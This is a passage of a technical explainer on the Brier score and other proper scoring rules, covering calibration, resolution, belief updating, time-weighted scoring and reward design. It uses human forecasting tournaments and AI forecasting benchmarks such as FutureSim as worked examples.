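A negative average score means the forecaster was so overconfident that they would have scored best by multiplying every probability by the same number, less than one half. Let A be the average probability given to the correct answer, counting 0 when the forecaster didn't name it, and let B be the average sum of the squared probabilities. The average score is 2A − B. Multiplying every probability by c would change the average score to 2cA − c²B, which is highest when c is A ÷ B. If the average score is negative, B is more than 2A, so A ÷ B is less than one half.

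Dawid proves in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that an honest forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, and who updates them by the rules of probability, expects to be well calibrated. Such a forecaster also expects an average skill score of at least 0. Forecasters' confidence in their own calibration is therefore no evidence of it, and only comparing their forecasts with the outcomes can reveal a problem.

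On a closed list of K outcomes, a calibrated forecaster expects a score of at least 1/K, rather than at least 0. This minimum is 0.5 on a yes-or-no question. The version of GPT-5.2 that scored about 0.13 against abstention on the Kalshi questions was therefore badly miscalibrated, even though its score was positive.

A calibrated forecaster can score below 0 on a short test through bad luck. Suppose a forecaster names one answer per question at 20%, and each answer has a 20% chance of being right. The expected score is 0.04. On ten questions, the chance that every answer is wrong, giving an average of −0.04, is 11%. On 330 independent questions, the average would be negative only if fewer than 33 answers were right, which is practically impossible when the expected number is 66.

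FutureSim's 330 questions aren't fully independent. Goel and colleagues classify 78 of them as about conflict and war, and one unexpected event in a war could make several forecasts wrong at once. A score slightly below 0 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be with 330 independent questions.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who gives five answers per question, each with a 2% chance of being right, and states 2% for each is perfectly calibrated but scores only 0.002. A forecaster who gives one answer per question, is right 70% of the time and always states 90% is overconfident, but scores 0.49 − 0.04 = 0.45 and is far more useful.

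On difficult questions, a forecaster can lose more points than they can gain. An answer with a 10% chance of being correct can add at most 0.01 to the score on average, while stating 50% for it lowers the score by 0.15 on average. The score on such questions therefore depends mainly on how well a forecaster avoids overconfidence.

### Brier's rain forecasts

Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five ranges, and the results show how much poor calibration at the top of the scale can worsen the score. The last two columns below give the score against abstention, counting both "rain" and "no rain". They assume that the forecasts in each range averaged its approximate midpoint (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9).

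| Stated chance of rain | How often it rained | Average score as stated | Average score if restated as the observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

In every range, it rained less often than the midpoint forecast, so the forecaster's probabilities of rain were consistently too high. The penalty for this was almost zero in the lowest range and 0.32 per forecast in the highest. Forecasts of about 90% scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have on the same occasions.

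An overall average would require the number of forecasts in each range, which the table doesn't give. Brier said that without those numbers, a good match between probabilities and frequencies isn't enough to judge usefulness, and that forecasts in the extreme ranges are generally the most useful. If the 85 forecasts were spread evenly, each range would hold 17. The gap of 0.4 in the top range would then be too large to attribute to chance, but the gap of 0.2 in the second range might be due to chance.

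### FutureSim's scores and overconfidence

Goel and colleagues published FutureSim's results in May 2026. GPT 5.5 had the best score relative to abstaining and the highest accuracy, about 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 came second and Qwen3.6 Plus came last. Only GPT 5.5's first forecasts scored above 0 on average. The three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3.6 Plus, were still below 0 at the end.

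Those results used each model's usual agent software, which supplies its tools and instructions. Goel and colleagues also built their own version, with structured notes and advice on how to forecast. With this version, the models that had started below 0 finished above 0. A negative score therefore reflects both the model and its software, and isn't a fixed limit on what the model can do.

GPT 5.5 ranked first despite many confident mistakes. Its final top answer was wrong on about three quarters of the questions. It had given that wrong answer a probability of at least 0.5 in 27.4% of these cases, and at least 0.75 in 9.1%. Mistakes made with a probability of at least 0.5 therefore affected roughly one question in five overall, and they lowered its average score by at least 0.07.

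Goel and colleagues take these figures as a sign of significant overconfidence. The share of wrong answers given a probability of 0.5 or more can't establish that alone, because a calibrated forecaster who says 60% is wrong 40% of the time. Overconfidence depends on how many of the answers at that level were right. Even if GPT 5.5 had given at least 0.5 to all its correct top answers, only about 55% of its answers at that level would have been right. The true figure is probably lower, which supports their reading.

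GLM 5.1, by contrast, had a negative score even though only 3.7% of its wrong top answers had a probability above 0.5. The factor-of-two rule explains how this can happen. An answer given a probability of 0.3 that comes true 10% of the time loses 0.03 on average, so many moderate overstatements can bring a forecaster's score below 0 even if it never gives an answer a high probability.

Goel and colleagues also ran GPT 5.5 at five levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model writes to itself before answering. Accuracy and score both improved with more effort, then levelled off after the second-highest setting. With no reasoning, the score was far below 0, while accuracy fell much less. The model still answered many questions correctly but overstated the probabilities of its answers. This is consistent with the reasoning that Goel and colleagues could read, since models spent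 a significant part of it deciding which probability to state.

Accuracy can also rise without improving the score. When GPT 5.5 answered each question from scratch one day before its closing date, its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 24.8% in the ordinary simulation, but its score was no better. Goel and colleagues attribute this to how the model distributed probability over the possible answers.

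### Newer models and recalibration

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave later models a different test, with 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of 1 July 2026. The agents could search only material published before that date. The paper reports the Brier Index, which converts to the score against abstention as follows. Calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across ten probability ranges.

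| Model | Brier Index | Score against abstention | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.4 | 0.65 | 0.058 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.5 | 0.64 | 0.110 |

The two models scored nearly the same, but Claude's probabilities were about twice as far from the observed frequencies. If each model's gap were the same size in every range, miscalibration would lower GPT-6 Astra's score by about 0.007 and Claude's by about 0.024. That 0.017 difference is roughly equal to the difference between their scores, so Claude may have separated "yes" from "no" just as well as GPT-6 Astra. The comparison is approximate, partly because GPT-6 Astra declined some political questions.

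Better information can also raise the score while calibration worsens. When a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, gained access to search, its calibration error rose from 0.125 to 0.139. Its Brier Index still rose from 50.3 to 51.8, because the gain in resolution outweighed the loss in calibration.

The gap between AI and the best human forecasters has narrowed since early 2026, when superforecasters still led on ForecastBench. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* appeared before a new round of superforecaster predictions planned for fall 2026. According to the article, the margins of error overlap, and the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

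Forecasters can remove some miscalibration by fitting a curve to past forecasts and using it to adjust each new probability. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus analyses and outside research, reports that one such method, Platt scaling, improved a system's Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. In a survey of forecasting bots from fall 2025, the habit that best distinguished the stronger winners from the weaker ones was limiting how high or low a probability could go. This makes sense because a few claims of certainty can greatly worsen a score, as in Kolassa's example.

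Recalibration of this kind doesn't change the resolution if the curve maps different stated probabilities to different new ones, because the forecasts stay in the same groups. A forecaster who gives 0.6 to good and bad answers alike can learn from the record to say 0.3 instead, but still won't know which answers are good.

### Using the score to train models

A score that rewards calibration is a natural choice for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way on about 52,000 open-ended questions. They compared three rewards on 207 questions from July 2025.

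| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, 0 if not | Score below 0 |
| Score against abstention for one answer | Better score, smaller gain in accuracy |
| Sum of the two | Equally good score, highest accuracy |

Damani and colleagues' theorem describes which response earns the most under the second reward, but training also depends on how much more it earns than the alternatives. An answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.0025, while "Unknown", stated with zero confidence, earns 0. The reward therefore gives the model almost no incentive to look for a real answer.

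Adding a point for a correct answer raises the expected reward for the 5% guess 21-fold, to 0.0525. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so 5% is still the best number to state. The model answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time with the combined reward, compared with 40% under the second reward. Chandak and colleagues conclude that using the score alone as the reward discouraged the model from exploring hard questions.

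They also report that training on 20,000 open-ended questions raised accuracy from 19.3% to 22.4% and the score against abstention from −0.009 to 0.086. A calibrated model with 19.3% accuracy would have an expected score of at least 0.037, the square of its accuracy, so miscalibration lowered the untrained model's score by at least 0.046. After training, the score was well above 0.050, the square of the new accuracy, so the model must have given its right answers higher probabilities than its wrong ones. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions instead raised the score only to 0.004.

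One variant first learned to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model, Grok-3-Mini, and then went through the same reinforcement learning. It was more accurate than the main model and almost perfectly calibrated, but its score was slightly lower. Because accuracy and calibration both improved, the lower score must come from lower resolution, the third term in the formula, which means the variant's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones less well.

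Chandak and colleagues report that calibration also improved on tests of factual knowledge and scientific reasoning that were not used in training. But consistency between forecasts did not improve everywhere. A model's probabilities for an event and for its opposite should sum to 1, but rewarding each answer separately doesn't force them to. One measure of how far they departed from 1 rose from 0.043 to 0.063.

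### Calibrated on average, wrong within groups

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated overall but miscalibrated in individual subjects if its errors cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives its top answer a probability of 0.5 on every question, and a test has equally many questions on sports and politics. If 80% of its top answers are right in sports and 20% in politics, half are right overall. Its average score is 0.25, which is what a calibrated forecaster with 50% accuracy and no resolution should get. But someone who relies on it only for politics is using forecasts whose average score is −0.05.

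The objection is a sound criticism of overall calibration, but the score already accounts for this problem. Stating 0.8 in sports and 0.2 in politics would score (0.64 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.34, which is 0.09 more than the agent's 0.25. This difference is a lack of resolution if an analyst groups the forecasts only by stated probability, and miscalibration if the analyst also groups them by subject. The agent's score is the same under both groupings.

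Bröcker proves that, under every strictly proper score, one forecaster has at least as much resolution as another if the first could reproduce the statistical pattern of the second's forecasts by adding random variation to their own. For example, an agent that uses the subject of a question is better informed than one that ignores it and always says 0.5. The better-informed agent could imitate the other by also saying 0.5 every time, so it has at least as much resolution.

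The overall average can hide miscalibration in particular subjects, so it helps to compute the average for each subject and apply the same test. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the average model had a Brier Index above 50 overall but only 49.1 on culture and 49.8 on weather. A calibrated forecaster's expected score is at least 50 on any set of yes-or-no questions, so these results hint at miscalibration in those two subjects. But each subject had only 13 to 77 questions, and shortfalls of less than one point could easily be luck.

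## How the score rewards updating

Most forecasting questions stay open for weeks or months, and forecasters can change their probabilities as news arrives. The Brier score gives them a reason to do so. If a forecaster updates correctly, the expected improvement in their score from new evidence can be calculated exactly, and it depends only on how far the evidence moves the probabilities.

### What new evidence is worth

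An honest forecaster with beliefs b₁, b₂, …, bₘ expects a score against abstention equal to the sum of their squares, b₁² + b₂² + … + bₘ². Suppose some news will arrive before the question closes, after which the forecaster will hold new beliefs b₁′, b₂′, …, bₘ′. If the forecaster is a Bayesian, meaning someone who updates by the rules of probability, the average of each new belief over everything the news might be equals the present belief. A forecaster who expected the news to raise a probability from 0.5 to 0.6 on average should already be saying 0.6.

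For a single outcome, the squared change in belief is

(b′ − b)² = b′² − 2bb′ + b².

Averaging over the possible news turns the middle term into −2b², because b′ averages b. This leaves

average of (b′ − b)² = average of b′² − b².

The right-hand side is the rise in what that outcome adds to the expected score. Adding up over all the outcomes gives

expected gain in score = expected sum of (b′ − b)².

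The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if no possible news would change any of the probabilities.

In the election example, the beliefs are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and the expected score is 0.38. Suppose the forecaster is about to learn only whether C won.

| News | Chance | New beliefs for A, B, C | Expected score afterwards | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C won | 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
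| C lost | 0.8 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.531 | 0.061 |
| Average | | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.245 |

The expected score rises from 0.38 to 0.625, and this gain of 0.245 is the average squared change in the probabilities. Four fifths of the gain comes from the possibility that C won. That has only a one in five chance, but learning it would move the probabilities much further. The result holds on average, so a correct update can still lower the score on a single question.

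The squared change also measures how much a forecaster loses by not updating. Someone who learns that C lost but keeps the old forecast is reporting probabilities they no longer believe, which worsens their expected score by the squared distance between report and belief, here 0.061. Because the distance is squared, missing minor news worsens the expected score very little.

Overreacting to evidence is still better than not reacting, as long as the change is less than twice what the evidence justifies. If the evidence justifies raising a probability from 0.3 to 0.5, raising it to 0.6 improves the expected score, though by less than raising it to 0.5 would. Raising it to 0.7 leaves the expected score unchanged, because 0.7 is as far from 0.5 as 0.3 is.

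### Testing whether updates are the right size

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same mathematics to test whether people update rationally. Their test needs only the sequence of stated probabilities, so it works even if nobody knows what evidence the forecaster saw. For a yes-or-no question it compares two quantities:

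- movement, the sum of the squared changes in the probability p
- uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is also the one-probability Brier score that an honest forecaster expects.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. With more than two outcomes, this holds for movement and uncertainty summed over all the outcomes, and the summed uncertainty is the expected Brier score on the original scale. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so the expected movement from the start of a question to its resolution equals the uncertainty at the start. In the election example, this is 0.62. Learning whether C won accounts for 0.245 of it, and learning the rest of the result accounts for 0.375.

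The chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is a tail, the chance drops to 0, a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If the first toss is a head, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. These two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

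If a forecaster's probabilities move more than their uncertainty falls, they are probably overreacting to news or forgetting earlier evidence. Movement smaller than the fall in uncertainty suggests that they are underreacting, or reading new evidence as support for an existing view. In one simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, giving each piece of evidence 15% too much weight produced 16% too much movement. Giving earlier beliefs 5% too little weight produced a similar excess, 14%, so the size of the excess doesn't show which mistake the forecaster made.

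One question is sometimes enough to show that someone moves too much. Starting from 50%, a Bayesian's total movement exceeds 2.69 less than 5% of the time, and eight swings between 20% and 80% add up to 2.88. Showing that someone moves too little takes many questions, because a Bayesian can also move very little on a single question. Suppose a politician has a 50% chance of getting through a long campaign without a gaffe and will win if there is none. As the days pass without one, a Bayesian's probability of victory rises in tiny steps, and the squares of these steps add up to almost nothing.

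The test can also catch a fault that a calibration check would miss. A forecaster who bases each day's forecast on only that day's news can be perfectly calibrated, because each probability is right given that news. But their forecasts will keep swinging without settling, so the movement will be too large. Their score will also be worse, because ignoring earlier news lowers resolution.

On the other hand, the test cannot detect news that a forecaster missed, because a day on which they ignored the news looks the same as a day without any. Someone who seldom returns to a question can therefore pass the test and still get a poor score.

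Random variation in the stated probabilities is another difficulty, because it adds twice its variance to the movement at each step. This matters for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. If a model's probabilities vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, restating them 50 times adds about 0.25 to the movement, which is as much as a forecast that starts at 50% should move in total. The same variation worsens the average one-probability Brier score by only 0.0025.

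*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the movement test to AI agents, along with a simpler test that *Martingale Score* (2025) also uses. The simpler test checks whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change next, which it wouldn't for a Bayesian. If high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, the model is becoming entrenched in its view. If high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the model overreacted earlier.

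### Being up to date and updating promptly

A forecaster can have an excellent forecast on the last day but have been slow to reach it. Suppose a question is open for ten days, and two forecasters each name only the correct answer. Both start by giving it a probability of 0.3, which scores 0.51 against abstention, and later raise it to 0.8, which scores 0.96. One raises it on day 4 and the other on day 9.

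| Day of the update | Score at the close | Average over ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Day 4 | 0.96 | 0.825 |
| Day 9 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The score at the close shows only that both forecasters ended up well informed. The time-weighted score, which averages the daily scores, also shows that one of them was well informed for much longer.

For each FutureSim question, Goel and colleagues define the time-weighted score as

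(score on day 1 + score on day 2 + … + score on day n) ÷ n,

where n is the number of days the question is open and each day's score is that of the forecast the agent holds, or 0 if it has not made one. They add the results for all the questions and multiply by 100. An agent therefore earns points every day for a good forecast, and loses points every day for a bad one, until it changes the forecast or the question closes.

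FutureSim's charts instead show, for each date, the average score of the forecasts an agent holds then, with closed questions fixed at their final scores. The last point on each curve measures how good the agent's final forecasts were, with no credit for reaching them early. But FutureSim instructed the agents to maximize the time-weighted score.

This mismatch doesn't affect honesty, because an agent's true beliefs are its best report every day under both measures. But the measures reward different uses of effort. The simulation began on 24 December 2025, so a question that closed on 1 January was open for eight days, and each day's delay in improving a forecast lost an eighth of the benefit. On a question that closed at the end of March, a day's delay lost only about 1%. An agent concerned only with final scores could leave all its research until the day before each question closed.

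The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015, also averaged daily scores. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes the method. Each forecast counted every day until the forecaster changed it. For the days before someone's first forecast, and for questions they skipped, the project filled in the average Brier score of the other forecasters in the same experimental group.

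Scoring people against the average forecaster gives them a different reason to wait. Suppose the other forecasters average a Brier score of 0.30 on a yes-or-no question, and a newcomer believes the chance of "yes" is 70%. The newcomer expects a score of 0.42, which is worse, so they do better by staying out until they know more. If the score is instead measured against abstention, the same forecast earns an expected 0.58 a day, so the newcomer has no reason to delay.

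Goel and colleagues also tried a reference of this kind. They ran three copies of the model DeepSeek V3.2 together, showed them the average of their forecasts, and told each copy its grade would be its own score minus the average score of the others. The copies' forecasts moved closer together, whereas in separate runs they moved apart. This surprised Goel and colleagues, because they had expected the grade to encourage forecasts that differed from the average.

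The Brier score only weakly encourages agents to do more than copy the average forecast. Copying is a fairly safe way to get a respectable score, because the average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. For example, if two agents give the correct answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, they score 0.36 and 0.84, which averages 0.60. A forecast of 0.4, halfway between them, scores 0.64.

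### Paying for each change

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the market scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for each improvement they make to a single public forecast. Anyone may change the forecast. After the question closes, each person who changed it receives the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

Suppose the public forecast gives the Seahawks a probability of 0.3 and names no other team. One person raises that probability to 0.5, and another then raises it to 0.8.

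| Change | Payment if the Seahawks win | Payment if they lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.75 − 0.51 = 0.24 | −0.25 + 0.09 = −0.16 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.96 − 0.75 = 0.21 | −0.64 + 0.25 = −0.39 |
| Total | 0.45 | −0.55 |

Forecasters can't change the forecast that was there before theirs, so subtracting its score doesn't affect which new forecast is best. A person who moves the public forecast to match their own beliefs expects a payment equal to the squared distance they moved it, which is the value of the evidence they bring. The organizer's total cost is limited because the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the last forecast's score minus the first's.

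This rule rewards people for updating before others do, whereas a time-weighted score rewards early updates regardless of what others do. If two people see the same news, the one who acts first collects the payment, but someone who is sure that nobody else has the news loses nothing by waiting. With only one forecaster, the payments add up to the final score minus a constant, so the rule would not make a lone FutureSim agent update any sooner. Honest reporting is also guaranteed to be the best strategy only for people who change the forecast once. Someone who can change it again might gain by moving it the wrong way, waiting for others to follow and then correcting it.

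### Questions that close early

Averaging the score over the days a question is open can make it no longer strictly proper if the answer affects how long the question stays open. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and they close early if it does. Atanasov and colleagues give the example of a question asking whether Bashar al-Assad would cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020.

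In an extreme case, a question closes after two days if the answer is "yes" and after ten days if it is "no". A forecaster believes the chance of "yes" is 20%. If the question is still open on the third day, they will know the answer is "no" and can report 0% from then on, so they only have to choose what to report on the first two days.

| Report on the first two days | Average if "yes" | Average if "no" | Expected average over open days | Expected total divided by ten |
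|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (honest) | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 56% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The exaggerated report has the better expected average. If the answer is "yes", the first two days make up the whole average. If it is "no", they make up only a fifth of it, and the other eight days have perfect scores. An error therefore counts five times as much when the answer is "yes", and the best report is

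(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56.

The incentive to exaggerate is smaller when the event could happen at any time. Suppose the same 20% chance is spread evenly over the ten days, so that each day has a 2% chance of ending with the question closing as "yes". The best report on the first day is then about 42%. The exaggeration shrinks as the deadline approaches, and on the tenth day the honest report is best.

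Dividing by the planned length instead of the actual length fixes the flaw. In the extreme case, the first two days then count for a fifth of the total whatever the answer is, and the honest report scores better, as the last column of the table shows. The days after an early close must have the same fixed value for everyone, such as 0. Filling them with the score of the last forecast would bring the problem back, because the report from the first two days would then count for all ten days if the answer was "yes".

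The Good Judgment Project averaged scores over the days a question was open, so its scores had this weakness whenever an event could close the question early. FutureSim also divides by the actual number of days, but its agents can see every closing date from the start. An agent therefore knows how much each day will count, and this weight is the same for every possible answer, so honest reporting is still the best policy.

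The closing dates give FutureSim's agents some help, though. Goel and colleagues set each date with hindsight, as the earliest day on which public evidence settled the answer. A real forecaster wouldn't know that date in advance, and it could be a clue to what happened. An agent that uses the clue is still reporting honestly, but it may score higher than it would in real life.

Setting the dates this way limits the reward for looking up answers that are already settled. One question that Goel and colleagues discarded asked which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles on 13 April 2026. GPT-5.5 searched the web and concluded that the evidence had already pointed to Mexico on 11 November 2025. If the question had stayed open until the meeting, a time-weighted score would mostly have rewarded agents for looking up the answer.

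### How people update

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Frequent updating was one of the key predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, time spent deliberating, training and working in a team.

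Atanasov and colleagues used four years of data from the tournament, with over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 questions, to measure how often people changed their forecasts, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the forecast they already had. In their example, a forecaster enters 25%, enters 25% again, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%. One of these four forecasts is a confirmation, and the two changes average 28 percentage points.

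Atanasov and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts, while the less skilled tended to confirm their first judgment or make large, infrequent changes. The study covered people who worked alone and updated their forecasts on at least ten questions. It compared each person's average daily score with those of others on the same question, so choosing easy questions didn't help.

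The success of small changes is consistent with the result that the value of evidence equals the squared change it produces, because the total movement that a Bayesian should expect depends on where they start. On a yes-or-no question, someone who rightly begins at 90% expects a total movement of 0.09, while someone who begins at 50% expects 0.25. People who are well informed from the outset have less to correct. This fits the finding that people who made small changes owed their advantage to their first forecasts. Frequent updaters, by contrast, improved over time.

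A randomized experiment gives better evidence that people can learn to update well, because frequent updating alone might only be a sign of diligence or interest. The project gave about half of its forecasters an hour of training. A Scientific American article by the researchers reports that the trained forecasters then made smaller and more frequent changes and were more accurate than the control group. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that part of the gain in accuracy came through the smaller changes. That conclusion is less certain than the overall effect of the training, because the researchers assigned the training at random but not the size of the changes, and the training also covered other skills, such as using base rates.

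Augenblick and Rabin applied their own test to the same tournament, using 593,218 probabilities from 3,408 forecasters. On average, the probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random error could explain this only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a belief of 50%, which they consider implausible. The excess was also a stable trait of individual forecasters. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other.

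Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, and about 1% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. A baseball prediction algorithm's forecasts moved 7% too little.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. This could explain why forecasts in the tournament moved too much, even though psychologists have long reported that people react too little to new evidence. Forecasters following the daily news see mostly weak evidence, so we would expect them to overreact.

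### How AI agents update

Some AI agents barely update unless told to. In Goel and colleagues' first runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then just advanced the calendar, so the researchers added instructions encouraging them to revise. GPT 5.5 did better, and its forecasts for Nepal's prime minister followed Polymarket prices with a short delay. Goel and colleagues attribute the delay to a news archive that was less fresh and had no social media posts.

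To measure how much the news helped, the researchers froze the archive on the first day. GPT 5.5's final accuracy was 17.9%, compared with 24.8% when new articles arrived every day. With the archive frozen, the model kept raising its confidence in its existing forecasts, even though its probabilities should hardly have changed without new articles. Its average score eventually fell below 0.

A forecaster who grows more confident without evidence will tend to show too little movement in the movement test. For example, raising a probability from 50% to 70% in four equal steps produces a movement of only 0.01, while uncertainty falls by 0.04. A Bayesian's probability can climb this smoothly only occasionally.

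Another experiment tested whether agents could recover from a bad start. All five agents started with the first forecasts made by Qwen3.6 Plus, the weakest agent, and used Goel and colleagues' own agent software. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by similar amounts, GLM 5.1 improved less, and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly improved. None reached an average score of 0, even though they could see that their forecasts were losing points. They could have scored very close to 0 on the first day by lowering every probability to almost 0.

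Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents were anchored to the forecasts they inherited. This may be partly due to their software's instructions not to forecast a question again from scratch, and to change a forecast only after finding specific new evidence. That advice is sensible when the forecasts are good, but in this experiment they were bad from the beginning, and correcting them didn't require new evidence.

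GPT 5.5 was more accurate when it forecast afresh on the eve of each closing date than when it updated its forecasts day by day (31.2% against 24.8%), but its score did not clearly improve. Goel and colleagues regard the difference in accuracy, about 21 questions out of 330, as a clear sign that the agent updates inefficiently. But the model also gave the fresh forecasts its full attention, so updating alone may not explain the difference. Fresh forecasts based on a single search were half as accurate as those based on full research, and their average score was far below 0.

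Notes from earlier days can help or hurt an agent's forecasts. Goel and colleagues tested three models without a memory, and all three performed worse. Agents with a memory often kept a reasonable forecast when a search returned weak or outdated articles, when they might otherwise have started over and changed it too much. But some agents came to treat their own earlier reasoning as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes.

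Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a more structured note, a summary that the agent rewrites after each search with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. On 400 questions from ForecastBench, adding this summary raised the Brier Index of Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 70.2 to 73.2 and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 70.3 to 72.3. GPT-5.4's index fell slightly from 71.2. The reason for the difference is unclear. With the summary, repeated runs of the two Gemini models agreed much more closely on questions from prediction markets, but GPT-5.4's did not.

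In a smaller test with 100 questions, the agent kept only its latest summary and search result. Its index was 75.1, compared with 72.7 when it kept the full history. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that discarding the older material did harm.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, examined how an agent's forecasts change as it researches a question. They trained two versions of a model called DeepForecaster to pause periodically, record their probabilities and evidence, and clear the raw search results. The table compares the one-probability Brier scores of the first and last recorded forecasts, where lower is better.

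| Source of questions | Number | DeepForecaster-PPO | DeepForecaster-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 229 | 0.200 to 0.160 | 0.176 to 0.183 |
| FutureX | 53 | 0.153 to 0.133 | 0.121 to 0.116 |
| Polymarket | 126 | 0.177 to 0.147 | 0.187 to 0.153 |

The score improved in five of the six comparisons, though the PPO version gained little in the last quarter of its research. In the sixth, the GRPO version's average confidence in its favoured answer rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its score became slightly worse. A calibrated forecaster whose confidence rose by that much on every question should have improved its score by about 0.02. On the Polymarket questions, both versions improved by about 0.03 while their confidence rose by less than two percentage points, so most of that gain must have come from correcting forecasts.

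Chai and colleagues describe two such corrections. One question asked whether Airbnb's stock would reach $188 during a certain week. The PPO version found a report of a price above that level and forecast 98%. It then accounted for the rule that only prices after the market's creation counted, and lowered its forecast in steps to 45%. The answer was "no", so the revision improved its one-probability score from 0.96 to 0.20.

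The other question was whether a character would say "leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The GRPO version started at 4% because the word is rare, then rose to 95% after finding that a central character is half leprechaun. The answer was "yes". In both cases the agent had also looked up the market price, so some of the improvement came from other people's forecasts.

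## Logarithmic and spherical scores compared with the Brier score

The Brier score is one of many strictly proper scores, and switching to another can change which forecaster ranks higher. The best-known alternatives are the logarithmic score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, and the spherical score, which came from psychology in the 1960s. Bröcker and Smith (2006) report in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts* that Good suggested varying the funding of Britain's Met Office with its logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting websites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use the Brier score and the logarithmic score, respectively.

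### How the two rules work

If outcome i occurs, the scores are

logarithmic score = ln pᵢ

spherical score = pᵢ ÷ √(p₁² + p₂² + … + pₘ²),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithmic score is 0 for certainty in the right outcome and minus infinity for giving it a probability of zero. The spherical score runs from 1 down to 0. Higher is better for both, so the natural comparison is with the score against abstention, which is 1 minus the Brier score.

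All three scores start from pᵢ, the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The linear score, which is pᵢ itself, rewards exaggeration, and each of the three removes that reward differently. The Brier score subtracts the sum of the squared probabilities, while the spherical score divides by the square root of that sum. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of pᵢ, so each further equal increase in pᵢ adds less to the score than the one before.

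Gneiting and Raftery list the Brier, logarithmic and spherical scores as strictly proper and give the distance between belief and report that each one penalizes. For the Brier score, this is the squared straight-line distance. For the spherical score, it depends on the angle between the belief and the report when both are drawn as arrows from the same point. The expected spherical score is the length of the belief arrow times the cosine of that angle, so it is highest when the arrows point the same way. This happens only when the report equals the belief, because the probabilities in each sum to 1.

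Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster with beliefs b₁, b₂, …, bₘ who reports p₁, p₂, …, pₘ loses on average

b₁ ln(b₁/p₁) + b₂ ln(b₂/p₂) + … + bₘ ln(bₘ/pₘ).

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who believes the probabilities b but reports p expects to lose the sum of b ln(b/p) over all outcomes. This sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1. Each b ln(p/b) is therefore at most p − b, and these differences add up to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The divergence is zero only when every p equals its b, so forecasters avoid an expected loss only by reporting what they believe.

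The table gives the expected scores of the five election reports from earlier, for a forecaster who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

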